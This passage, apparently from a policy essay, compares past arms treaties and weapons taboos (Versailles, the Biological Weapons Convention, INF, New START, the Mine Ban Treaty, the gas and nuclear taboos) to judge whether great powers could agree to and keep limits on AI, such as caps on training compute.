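One benefit of waiting is that it would give engineers time to build secure reporting devices. Whether they could finish soon enough depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. Building devices that could withstand a hostile state is estimated to take at least two years. In that time, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would come to need about 11,000 at the slower rate and fewer than 30 at the faster one.

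## What past arms treaties between rivals achieved

Some arms treaties between rival governments stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories, while others provided for no inspectors at all. Realists and their critics both cite the results. Five treaties are useful to compare because they differ in how much a state could gain by cheating, how easily other states could detect it, and how those states responded.

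### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 long-service volunteers and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany signed after losing a war and under threat of invasion, so the treaty doesn't show what a great power will freely accept. Germany also had a strong incentive to cheat because the neighboring French army was several times larger than its own.

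Allied officers inspected German barracks and factories and reported many violations. The German army moved its most sensitive work abroad, and from 1925 it trained pilots at a secret airfield in the Soviet Union. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the cooperation between the German and Soviet armies in December 1926, but the inspections still ended in January 1927.

The Allies once punished Germany for violating the Versailles arms limits, keeping troops in Cologne about a year longer than planned. But when Hitler openly announced conscription and an air force in March 1935, they only protested. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of its own, far above the Versailles limits. Enforcing the treaty would have meant sending soldiers, as France had done in 1923 when it occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. That occupation had been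 expensive and had divided France from Britain. The case fits Iklé's warning that detection does not deter a state that expects to withstand the reaction.

The Treaty of Versailles's limits on the German military had some effect. When Hitler took power in 1933, Germany still had an army of about 100,000 men and no air force fit for a war. Secret training shortened the later build-up, but Germany could not hide the conscripts and factories that large-scale rearmament required. The Allies had years to respond, though they did not use them. If a state broke out of an AI treaty, its rivals might have only months.

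### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after advisers concluded that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories, and the wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Cheating was tempting because a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory.

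In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, giving outsiders a strong clue that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders raised the matter with Gorbachev privately, partly because they did not want to weaken him. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States still accuses it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

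This case is Dodge and Hochberg's best evidence. A democracy complied while an authoritarian state cheated on a huge scale for about 17 years and faced almost no consequences. The convention is also the closest parallel to a ban on certain AI research, which would be about as hard to verify. However, the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, so American restraint did little harm to the United States. A similar failure over AI could do far more harm if cheating gave a state a decisive advantage.

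Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and would learn the secrets of American drug companies and the country's biodefence programme. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

### The INF Treaty

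The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft remained legal.

Cheating on the INF Treaty would have been attractive because the missiles it banned were mobile and easy to hide. The treaty therefore let each side inspect the other's missile bases at short notice and keep inspectors permanently outside one factory. Inspectors used a neutron sensor to tell the banned SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent measurement of whether a system is dangerous. That is a serious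 problem for a rule about what models can do, but less so for a cap on training.

Both armies scrapped new weapons that they wanted. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including a type that its generals insisted had a range outside the treaty's limits. In return, the United States removed missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the banned Soviet missiles could not reach most of the United States. The treaty was a good bargain for Moscow, but it required a large and visible sacrifice.

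The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia reportedly tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one, which allowed it to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied the accusation and had deployed the missile by 2017.

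Washington restricted exports to two Russian companies, started work on a missile of its own and left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. These steps hurt Russia very little, because it already had its missile and had complained for years that the treaty barred it from building weapons that neighbours such as China could build. American officials had the same complaint about China. Still, the treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of both arsenals for about two decades.

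### New START, with and without inspectors

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Either country could have broken the warhead limit without building anything, by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and in 2011 both used all of them, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2018 they had made 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, by the count of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control. The two governments declared these totals:

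| Date | Russian deployed warheads | American deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011, when the treaty took effect | 1,537 | 1,800 |
| September 2016 | 1,796 | 1,367 |
| February 2018, when the limits began to apply | 1,444 | 1,350 |
| September 2022 | 1,549 | 1,420 |

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how inspectors checked warhead numbers. On arrival at a base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. If one missile in ten had carried undeclared warheads and inspectors had chosen at random, ten inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If only one missile in fifty had carried them, the chance would have been 18 per cent. The inspections were therefore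 much better at deterring large violations than small ones.

Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. Russia had last declared one warhead fewer than the limit allowed, so without inspections or data Washington could no longer be sure that Russia was complying. The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number.

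The State Department did not think that Russia's violations threatened American security, though a critic quoted by RFE/RL argued that the United States should not have kept the limits without demanding that inspections resume. A few extra warheads matter little to a country with more than a thousand. An AI limit would be much easier to live with if small violations of it were also harmless.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called for a better treaty. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. Russia said it would stay within the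 old limits as long as the United States did. Both sides could probably have kept the limits for another year, but the limits lapsed largely because one side wanted better terms, much as Fearon's bargaining model would predict.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

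### The Mine Ban Treaty and Russia's neighbours

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty has no routine inspections. Members report on their own stocks each year, and campaigners and journalists look for violations.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. A few have been accused of using them, but most have kept to the ban, even though mines are a cheap way to defend a long border. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

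Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five of its neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, to give notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five left openly, and since Russia had never accepted the ban, they broke no promise to it. Because they had complied, they now have to replace mines that they had paid to destroy.

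Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. The wartime clause was meant to hold members to the ban when they most want to escape it, but it did not stop Ukraine from declaring a suspension while fighting for its survival.

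### Why some limits last

In two studies from 2022 and 2023, Scharre and Lamberth looked for patterns in a much longer list of cases, from ancient bans on poison to modern missile treaties. They argue that a limit succeeds when states want it and can make it work. Both studies came out before New START expired and Russia's neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty.

How much states want a limit depends on how horrible or destabilising the weapon seems, weighed against its military value, and military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have mostly given up only chemical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons "that are not especially valuable".

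Whether a limit works depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether others can see violations and how many states must agree. Accidents can undo a rule that both sides want. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Autonomous weapons could also break a rule by accident.

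In wartime, complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The American–Soviet missile treaties were complicated but still worked for a time. The two studies attribute this partly to the treaties having only two parties and governing what states built in peacetime. A cap on AI training agreed by the United States and China would share both advantages.

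The CNAS study warns that a state could show inspectors permitted software and change it after they left. It suggests regulating what outsiders can see instead. For example, states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could prohibit all small armed drones, intelligent or not. They could also agree on how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels. The 2023 article is more hopeful about controlling computing power, because even imperfect controls can work, but it warns that trained models spread quickly. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals.

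These patterns are plausible, but judgments of success may not last. Both studies counted the Mine Ban Treaty as a success, and within three years five members had left. This fits the studies' own warning that a weapon's value changes over time. The studies also call a limit successful if it restrains what states do, but judging that requires knowing what states would have done without it.

### Whether states sign only what they would have done anyway

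Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states keep most of their treaties. They blamed most violations on vague wording or lack of means, so they thought clarification and assistance would do more good than punishment. In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied to them and like-minded scholars that compliance means little unless a treaty has depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. They argued that states gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so the threat of punishment has to be greater too.

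A simple model with invented payoffs shows how a record of compliance can mislead a historian. A treaty of depth d gives each side a benefit of d in every round. A side that cheats gains an extra d² once, and then the treaty collapses. With δ again as the discount factor, complying is at least as good as cheating when d ≤ δ/(1 − δ). Governments with a δ of 0.5 can sustain a depth of 1, and those with a δ of 0.8 can sustain a depth of 4. If they know this, they will sign nothing deeper, and the historian will find perfect compliance. The historian would be wrong to infer that they would also keep a treaty of depth 10.

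The timing of Russia's warhead cuts suggests that New START's limit made a difference. Russia was already under the limit when the treaty took effect, but its count later rose to 1,796, and it then cut 352 warheads in the 17 months before the limit began to apply. Some of the older missiles were due for retirement anyway. The INF Treaty is stronger evidence that a treaty can change what rivals do, since neither side would have destroyed its new missiles alone.

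Later researchers tried to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons states sign it. The best-known dispute is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which states promise not to restrict payments for trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states imposed fewer restrictions if they had accepted the article. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that these states had differed from the others before they signed, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories and still found an effect, though their method can correct only for differences that researchers can measure.

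Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for how willing each state had been to join. This is good evidence that a security treaty can restrain some states. It is weaker evidence that one can restrain great powers, since the treaty lets the five largest nuclear states of its day keep their arsenals.

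Selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are, if states write them mainly where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Nobody knows which kind of selection is stronger in arms control.

One way around the problem is to look at states whose interests changed after they signed. Russia's neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia secretly broke the INF Treaty once it wanted intermediate-range missiles. After 2022 it ended inspections under New START but more or less kept to the limits, perhaps only because it wanted to keep the United States from deploying its spare warheads. In these cases the treaties delayed but did not stop states that had turned against them.

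### The realists' predictions

Some critics of AI treaties predict that rivals will not sign them. Others predict that rivals will sign and cheat, or will sign only treaties that require no sacrifice.

| Treaty | Did rivals accept it freely? | Did a member secretly break it? | Did members give up something they valued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | No, the victors imposed it | Yes, Germany | Yes, Germany |
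| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes, the Soviet Union | The United States gave up little; the Soviet Union kept its programme |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes, Russia, after about 20 years | Yes, both sides |
| New START | Yes | Perhaps, by a few warheads | Some warheads |
| Mine Ban Treaty | The largest military powers stayed out | Possibly a few; those that left gave notice | Yes, for states with long borders to defend |

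Five cases are too few to show how often treaties fail. Members secretly broke at least three of them, but even if the five were a random sample, the true rate of secret violation could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. The sample is also not random, because people remember treaties that failed dramatically. None of the five was a bargain between the United States and China. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that those two countries lead in AI, whereas the United States and Russia dominated nuclear arms control.

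A single case can still refute a general claim. Rivals do sometimes give up weapons they value, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Detection is not always enough to stop cheating, since Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles continued after they were discovered.

The prediction that rivals will not sign is wrong as a general rule. The prediction that they will cheat has much better support, especially where violations are easy to hide or the victims respond weakly. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that democracies comply and authoritarian states cheat has less support. They cite Germany after Versailles, but Germany was a democracy when its army was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union. The authoritarian Soviet Union later destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched. These facts fit Mearsheimer's view that all kinds of states behave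 in much the same way.

The prediction that states will accept only painless rules fits American membership of the Biological Weapons Convention and perhaps much of New START, but not the INF Treaty or the Washington Naval Treaty, under which navies scrapped battleships. However, the states that signed those last two treaties kept enough other weapons to feel safe. After the INF Treaty, each superpower still had thousands of long-range nuclear warheads. None of these cases shows a leading state freely giving up a technology that it expected to decide the balance of power, so they cannot settle whether the United States would accept a training cap if it thought of AI that way.

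## Whether stigma restrains states that nobody can punish

The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using them. None of their enemies had nuclear weapons, so penalties alone would have given these states little reason to hold back. Constructivists think stigma helps explain this restraint. If they are right, a rule on AI might hold even where nobody could detect or punish a violation.

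### The nuclear taboo

Tannenwald (1999) makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Nuclear Taboo*. She defines a norm as a shared expectation about right and wrong behaviour, and a taboo as an especially strong prohibition on something people consider dangerous. The nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, not the record of non-use, which could have other causes.

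In her account, the taboo holds back leaders who are tempted to strike and also shapes how they see weapons and themselves, so a government that thinks of itself as civilised puts nuclear bombs in a different class from ordinary ones. As a side effect, weapons outside the forbidden class attract less criticism. Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* that the firestorms in Tokyo in 1945 caused more destruction than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but incendiary bombs never acquired the same stigma.

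Realists can explain most of these cases without a taboo. In the early years the United States was short of bombs and aircraft to carry them. Later, leaders doubted that nuclear weapons would achieve much against scattered troops, or worried about the long-term consequences of using them. A tradition of non-use also suits a country that can win most of its wars with conventional weapons. Tannenwald acknowledged in a later article that realists would see any such tradition as reflecting the interests of the nuclear powers. She answers that peace movements and non-nuclear states did much to create the norm, while American officials resisted it for decades. That is good evidence that Washington did not invent the taboo for its own benefit, though it may still have kept to the taboo for that reason.

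Tannenwald claims only that no explanation of the restraint is complete without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. Even this claim is hard to test because the rival causes affect one another. Officers who regard a weapon as unusable will not train with it or plan for it, so it will be of little use in a war. A historian who finds that leaders rejected a nuclear strike as impractical can't easily tell whether stigma had made it impractical.

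### How gas became a forbidden weapon

Chemical weapons are a better test, because states have used them often enough to compare cases. Richard Price, who wrote the standard history of the chemical taboo, thinks it owes a lot to luck. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had built one, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare officers exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, and opponents of gas repeated their claims. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, an expert subcommittee recommended forbidding gas only against cities and other civilian targets, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

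This history counts against the view that states banned gas because it was useless. Price and Tannenwald note that armed forces often judged it useful. They also note that soldiers can protect themselves against gas better than against most modern weapons, which makes it harder to explain why people find gas especially horrifying.

They measure the strength of the taboo partly by what violators say. In the First World War, Germany openly defended chlorine as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery, and an American senator made a similar argument against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, denied it until the last year of the war, and then pleaded self-defence without claiming that gas was humane. This is a sensible measure, but it doesn't distinguish shame from fear of punishment, because a state that merely fears sanctions also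 has reason to deny using gas.

### The Second World War in Europe

In World War II, Germany and Britain both stockpiled gas but never used it against each other in battle. Moral revulsion cannot explain much of Germany's restraint, since the same government murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers. Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation, but it leaves a puzzle about why other limits failed. Between the wars, governments had denounced gas, the bombing of civilians and submarine attacks on merchant ships, and when war began, Britain and Germany wanted to observe limits on all three. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) tries to explain why only the limit on gas survived.

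The restraint on using gas in the Second World War also survived accidents that could have been expected to end it. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly but on thin evidence, that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. Legro estimates that about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers. The Allies covered it up at first, then admitted that the gas was theirs. At Anzio a German shell released Allied gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German opponent that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

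Legro attributes this forbearance to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the best way to fight. The German army prized fast movement, and gas slowed it down. Many British officers disliked gas and the civilian chemists who came with it, and the Royal Air Force did not want to give up bomber space for it. Both sides therefore looked for reasons to overlook incidents. But the Royal Air Force believed in bombing cities, so when German bombs fell on London by mistake, it was ready to treat the mistake as a provocation.

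Legro tested this explanation on seven cases of submarine, air and chemical warfare against three older theories, which trace escalation to the confusion of war, to the security dilemma or to the general tendency of armed forces to escalate. The cultural explanation was correct in all seven cases, and the others were correct in two or three each, about as well as chance. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Legro inferred each service's culture from much the same history that he was explaining. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, also gave more weight to material causes. Germany was short of raw materials and lacked deliverable supplies of its newest agents, and its armed forces feared Allied retaliation.

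The European case supports stigma only indirectly. Legal and moral opposition helped to keep gas out of ordinary military planning between the wars, but fear of retaliation and the habits of the armed services explain most of the remaining restraint. Public condemnation is not enough by itself, since people had also condemned the bombing of cities and states bombed them anyway.

### Enemies who could not reply in kind

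Cases in which the victim had little or no gas of its own separate the two explanations better.

| Case | Did the stronger side use gas? | Penalty for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | None beyond the sanctions already imposed for the invasion |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Yes | Almost none during the war |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No | |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Yes | Condemnation, but no UN sanctions |
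| Syria against rebels, 2013–18 | Yes | Loss of most of its stockpile, limited air strikes, loss of voting rights |

Every user in the table attacked an enemy that could not retaliate effectively with gas, as realists would expect. But the table leaves out most of the wars in which a state could have done the same but did not. Price and Tannenwald list Spain, Korea, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Some of these are weaker examples than they once seemed. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam to drive fighters out of tunnels, the historian Christophe Lafaye has documented French units using toxic gas in Algerian caves, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. Even so, no army made lethal gas a routine weapon in those wars.

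The American decision not to use gas on the Pacific islands is the best evidence for the taboo. Japanese soldiers were dug into caves where gas would have been very effective, but American troops burned them out with flamethrowers instead. President Roosevelt had said publicly that the opinion of civilised mankind had outlawed such weapons. Legro shows that British commanders worried for some time about Japanese gas attacks on India, so Price and Tannenwald go too far when they say there was no threat of retaliation. But by 1944 that danger had passed, and the Allies still did not use gas.

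Iraq's use of gas shows how little punishment a violator may face. UN investigators confirmed it in 1984. The United States condemned Iraq that March and restored full diplomatic relations in November, because it feared an Iranian victory more. Iraq went on to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. That July its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Western critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." In a public radio interview, BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price argued that Iraq's earlier denials had helped to mark gas as aberrant, which may be true but did not protect the Iranians.

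Syria faced heavier consequences for using chemical weapons. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Two months after the attack, Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack had reinforced the norm against chemical weapons, because governments and the public were outraged and both sides in the war denied responsibility. That judgment was premature, since Syrian forces went on to use chlorine repeatedly and used sarin again in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase that year, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes in 2018, while Russia used its veto to shut down the UN's main investigation. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December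 2024. The stigma was strong enough to make other states act, but the Syrian government still thought gas was worth using.

The violation in Ukraine is less dramatic. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, reported in November 2024 that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas that police use but that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. In 2025 it reported finding CS in samples from later incidents. It did not identify who had used the gas in any of these reports. The United States has accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent, and Dutch and German intelligence said in July 2025 that Russian chemical attacks were becoming more frequent. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine. Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions on Russian chemical units, and in 2023 Russia failed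 to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. These penalties are small for a country already under heavy sanctions for the war.

Tear gas is a hard case for a taboo because people are used to their own police using it. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, doubt that its use in war would provoke much public aversion, even though it is illegal. Stigma is better at preventing central violations of a rule than marginal ones, and a state testing the rule is likely to start with the marginal ones.

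### How Americans weigh the bomb

Researchers have also looked for the nuclear taboo in public opinion. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked a national sample of Americans about destroying a terrorist nuclear laboratory. When nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to succeed, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed (90 per cent against 45), about half preferred it. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that most people judge nuclear weapons by whether they work.

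In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a harsher test, based on a 2015 poll. The poll described a war in which Iran had attacked first and an invasion would kill 20,000 Americans. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred to end the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 48 per cent did even when it would kill two million. When the strike was a conventional bombing raid that would also kill 100,000, about two-thirds preferred it. Support for the smaller strike was therefore about 11 points lower when it was nuclear, which shows an aversion too weak to call a taboo.

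Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report the newest version of this experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. In 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults online, half of them women, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They told different groups that continuing the ground war, which the United States would win anyway, would kill anywhere from 100 to 40,000 Americans, and they gave one further group no figure. Support for the smaller nuclear strike rose from 14 per cent with no figure to 50 per cent at 40,000 deaths. Support for the strike killing two million rose from 15 to 36 per cent.

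Many people changed their minds as American losses grew, which doesn't fit a taboo. The answers don't fit a careful weighing of consequences either. More than a fifth of respondents would have used the bomb to save 100 soldiers, and support at that level changed little whether the bomb killed 1,000 Iranians for each American saved or 20,000. People who favoured harsh punishment at home, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who favoured it least. Still, half the respondents refused even the smaller strike with 40,000 American lives at stake.

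Allison and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the weapon itself. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 Americans pairs of imaginary strikes and randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Deaths mattered most, but with deaths held constant, respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often chose a deadlier or less effective strike to avoid a weapon they disliked. This is probably the best experimental evidence that stigma exists apart from the harm a weapon does.

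Foreigners may also fail to condemn a state that breaks a taboo. In experiments in the United States and India that Joshua Schwartz described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use by another country. They were no more critical of an ally or partner than of their own government. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so stigma would have had to restrain the attacker without the threat of nuclear retaliation.

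Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports an experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco which found that Russian public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, although Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 might have been expected to weaken the norm further. Russians may hide their real views from pollsters during the war, but they had reason to do so before it too.

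### From the public to the people who decide

Respondents in these surveys know that nobody will die because of their answers. They are also told that the bomb will work and end the war, which no president could know, and they learn little about how allies and other nuclear powers would respond. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) found substantial differences between British members of parliament and British citizens, so surveys of the public are a poor guide to the views of the people who would decide.

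Public opinion can still influence what officials and legislators advise. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues asked 420 American government employees and 103 British members of parliament to advise their leader after a hypothetical Iranian chemical attack on their troops. Some read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, others that 81 per cent opposed it. Among the Americans, 57 per cent of those who read that the public was in favour were likely to recommend a nuclear strike, compared with 34 per cent of those who read that it was opposed. Among the British, the shares were 35 per cent and 19 per cent, though with so few respondents the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Public opinion made less difference when the scenario said the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon.

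Few of these officials would take part in such a decision, but the result suggests that public opinion can push leaders either way. In Slovic and colleagues' experiment, support for using the bomb grew as American casualties rose. A taboo that depends on public disapproval would then be weakest in a long and bloody war, when leaders are most tempted to break it.

### Machines that select people

Around the end of 2020, Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for opponents of autonomous weapons. It found that 61 per cent of respondents opposed using these weapons in war and 21 per cent supported it. Two-thirds of those who objected said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line.

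Public opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people see a military need for them, much as opposition to nuclear use does. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. In a later American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka compared three possible reasons for the public's dislike. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people thought the machine would make more mistakes than a human operator. They found only limited evidence that people objected because they thought machine killing violates human dignity, and no evidence that worries about who would be responsible affected attitudes.

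This matters because better machines would remove an objection to mistakes but not an objection on grounds of dignity. The ranking by Allison and colleagues suggests the same, since people preferred weapons they thought of as clean and precise, which is how manufacturers describe autonomous drones.

Price and Tannenwald's test of what violators say gives mixed results. In October 2023 the Ukrainian developer of a drone called the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that it had already carried out small-scale attacks on Russian forces without human oversight. No government that used gas in recent decades has spoken so openly about it, and the developer's statement brought no penalty. But when journalists reported in 2024 that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to mark thousands of people in Gaza as targets, the Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify terrorists and said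 that its software only helped human analysts. It evidently thought that letting a machine choose whom to kill would look bad.

It is hard to say whether the war in Ukraine has weakened this stigma. The Ipsos poll came before the invasion, and much of the autonomy used there is more limited than the kind people object to. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio links, so both have fitted drones with software that keeps following a target, usually one a human has picked, after the operator loses contact. But it is a small step from following a chosen vehicle to finding the next one, and soldiers under fire have strong reasons to take it.

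Legro's history suggests that the armed forces' view will matter more than the public's. British and German officers disliked gas and found excuses not to retaliate when accidents happened. Today's armies want autonomous drones because they spare soldiers and keep working when jammed, so they are more likely to treat a rival's first use as permission to use their own.

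## Which AI limits the great powers accept and refuse

Before states can punish or condemn a forbidden use of AI, they have to agree on what to forbid. Many critics of AI treaties think this is impossible because AI is too general a technology to prohibit.

### Whether AI is too general to prohibit

The same model can translate a letter, repair a hospital's software and identify a tank in drone footage. A treaty that defined "military AI" broadly would cover much of the civilian economy, and no government would sign it. An army could comply with a narrow definition by relabelling its software. Either definition would soon go out of date. This difficulty underlies Lamberth and Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity.

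The objection defeats a ban on AI as a whole, but few arms treaties ban a whole technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban chlorine, which purifies drinking water, or phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories use to make plastics. It forbids states to make or hold toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes and in suitable quantities, so it also covers newly invented poisons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons into orbit but allows them to build rockets. A rule on AI could likewise forbid one purpose, such as letting software order a nuclear launch, without restricting the underlying model.

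Inspectors can measure how much computing the largest training runs use without knowing what the models are for. How many developers a cap would affect depends on where it is set. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, and a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $60 million in computing. Few organisations can spend that on one model, so a cap at that level would not affect most developers. A run of 10^24 costs about $600,000, which many start-ups and some universities could raise, so a cap there would affect a good deal of ordinary research.

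A cap on AI training would still hold back civilian uses along with military ones, because the same training run serves both. The objection is therefore best read as being about how much states would have to give up. Governments can write a rule on AI, but one strict enough to matter may require them to give up far more than a limit on missiles would.

### Human control of nuclear weapons and major operations

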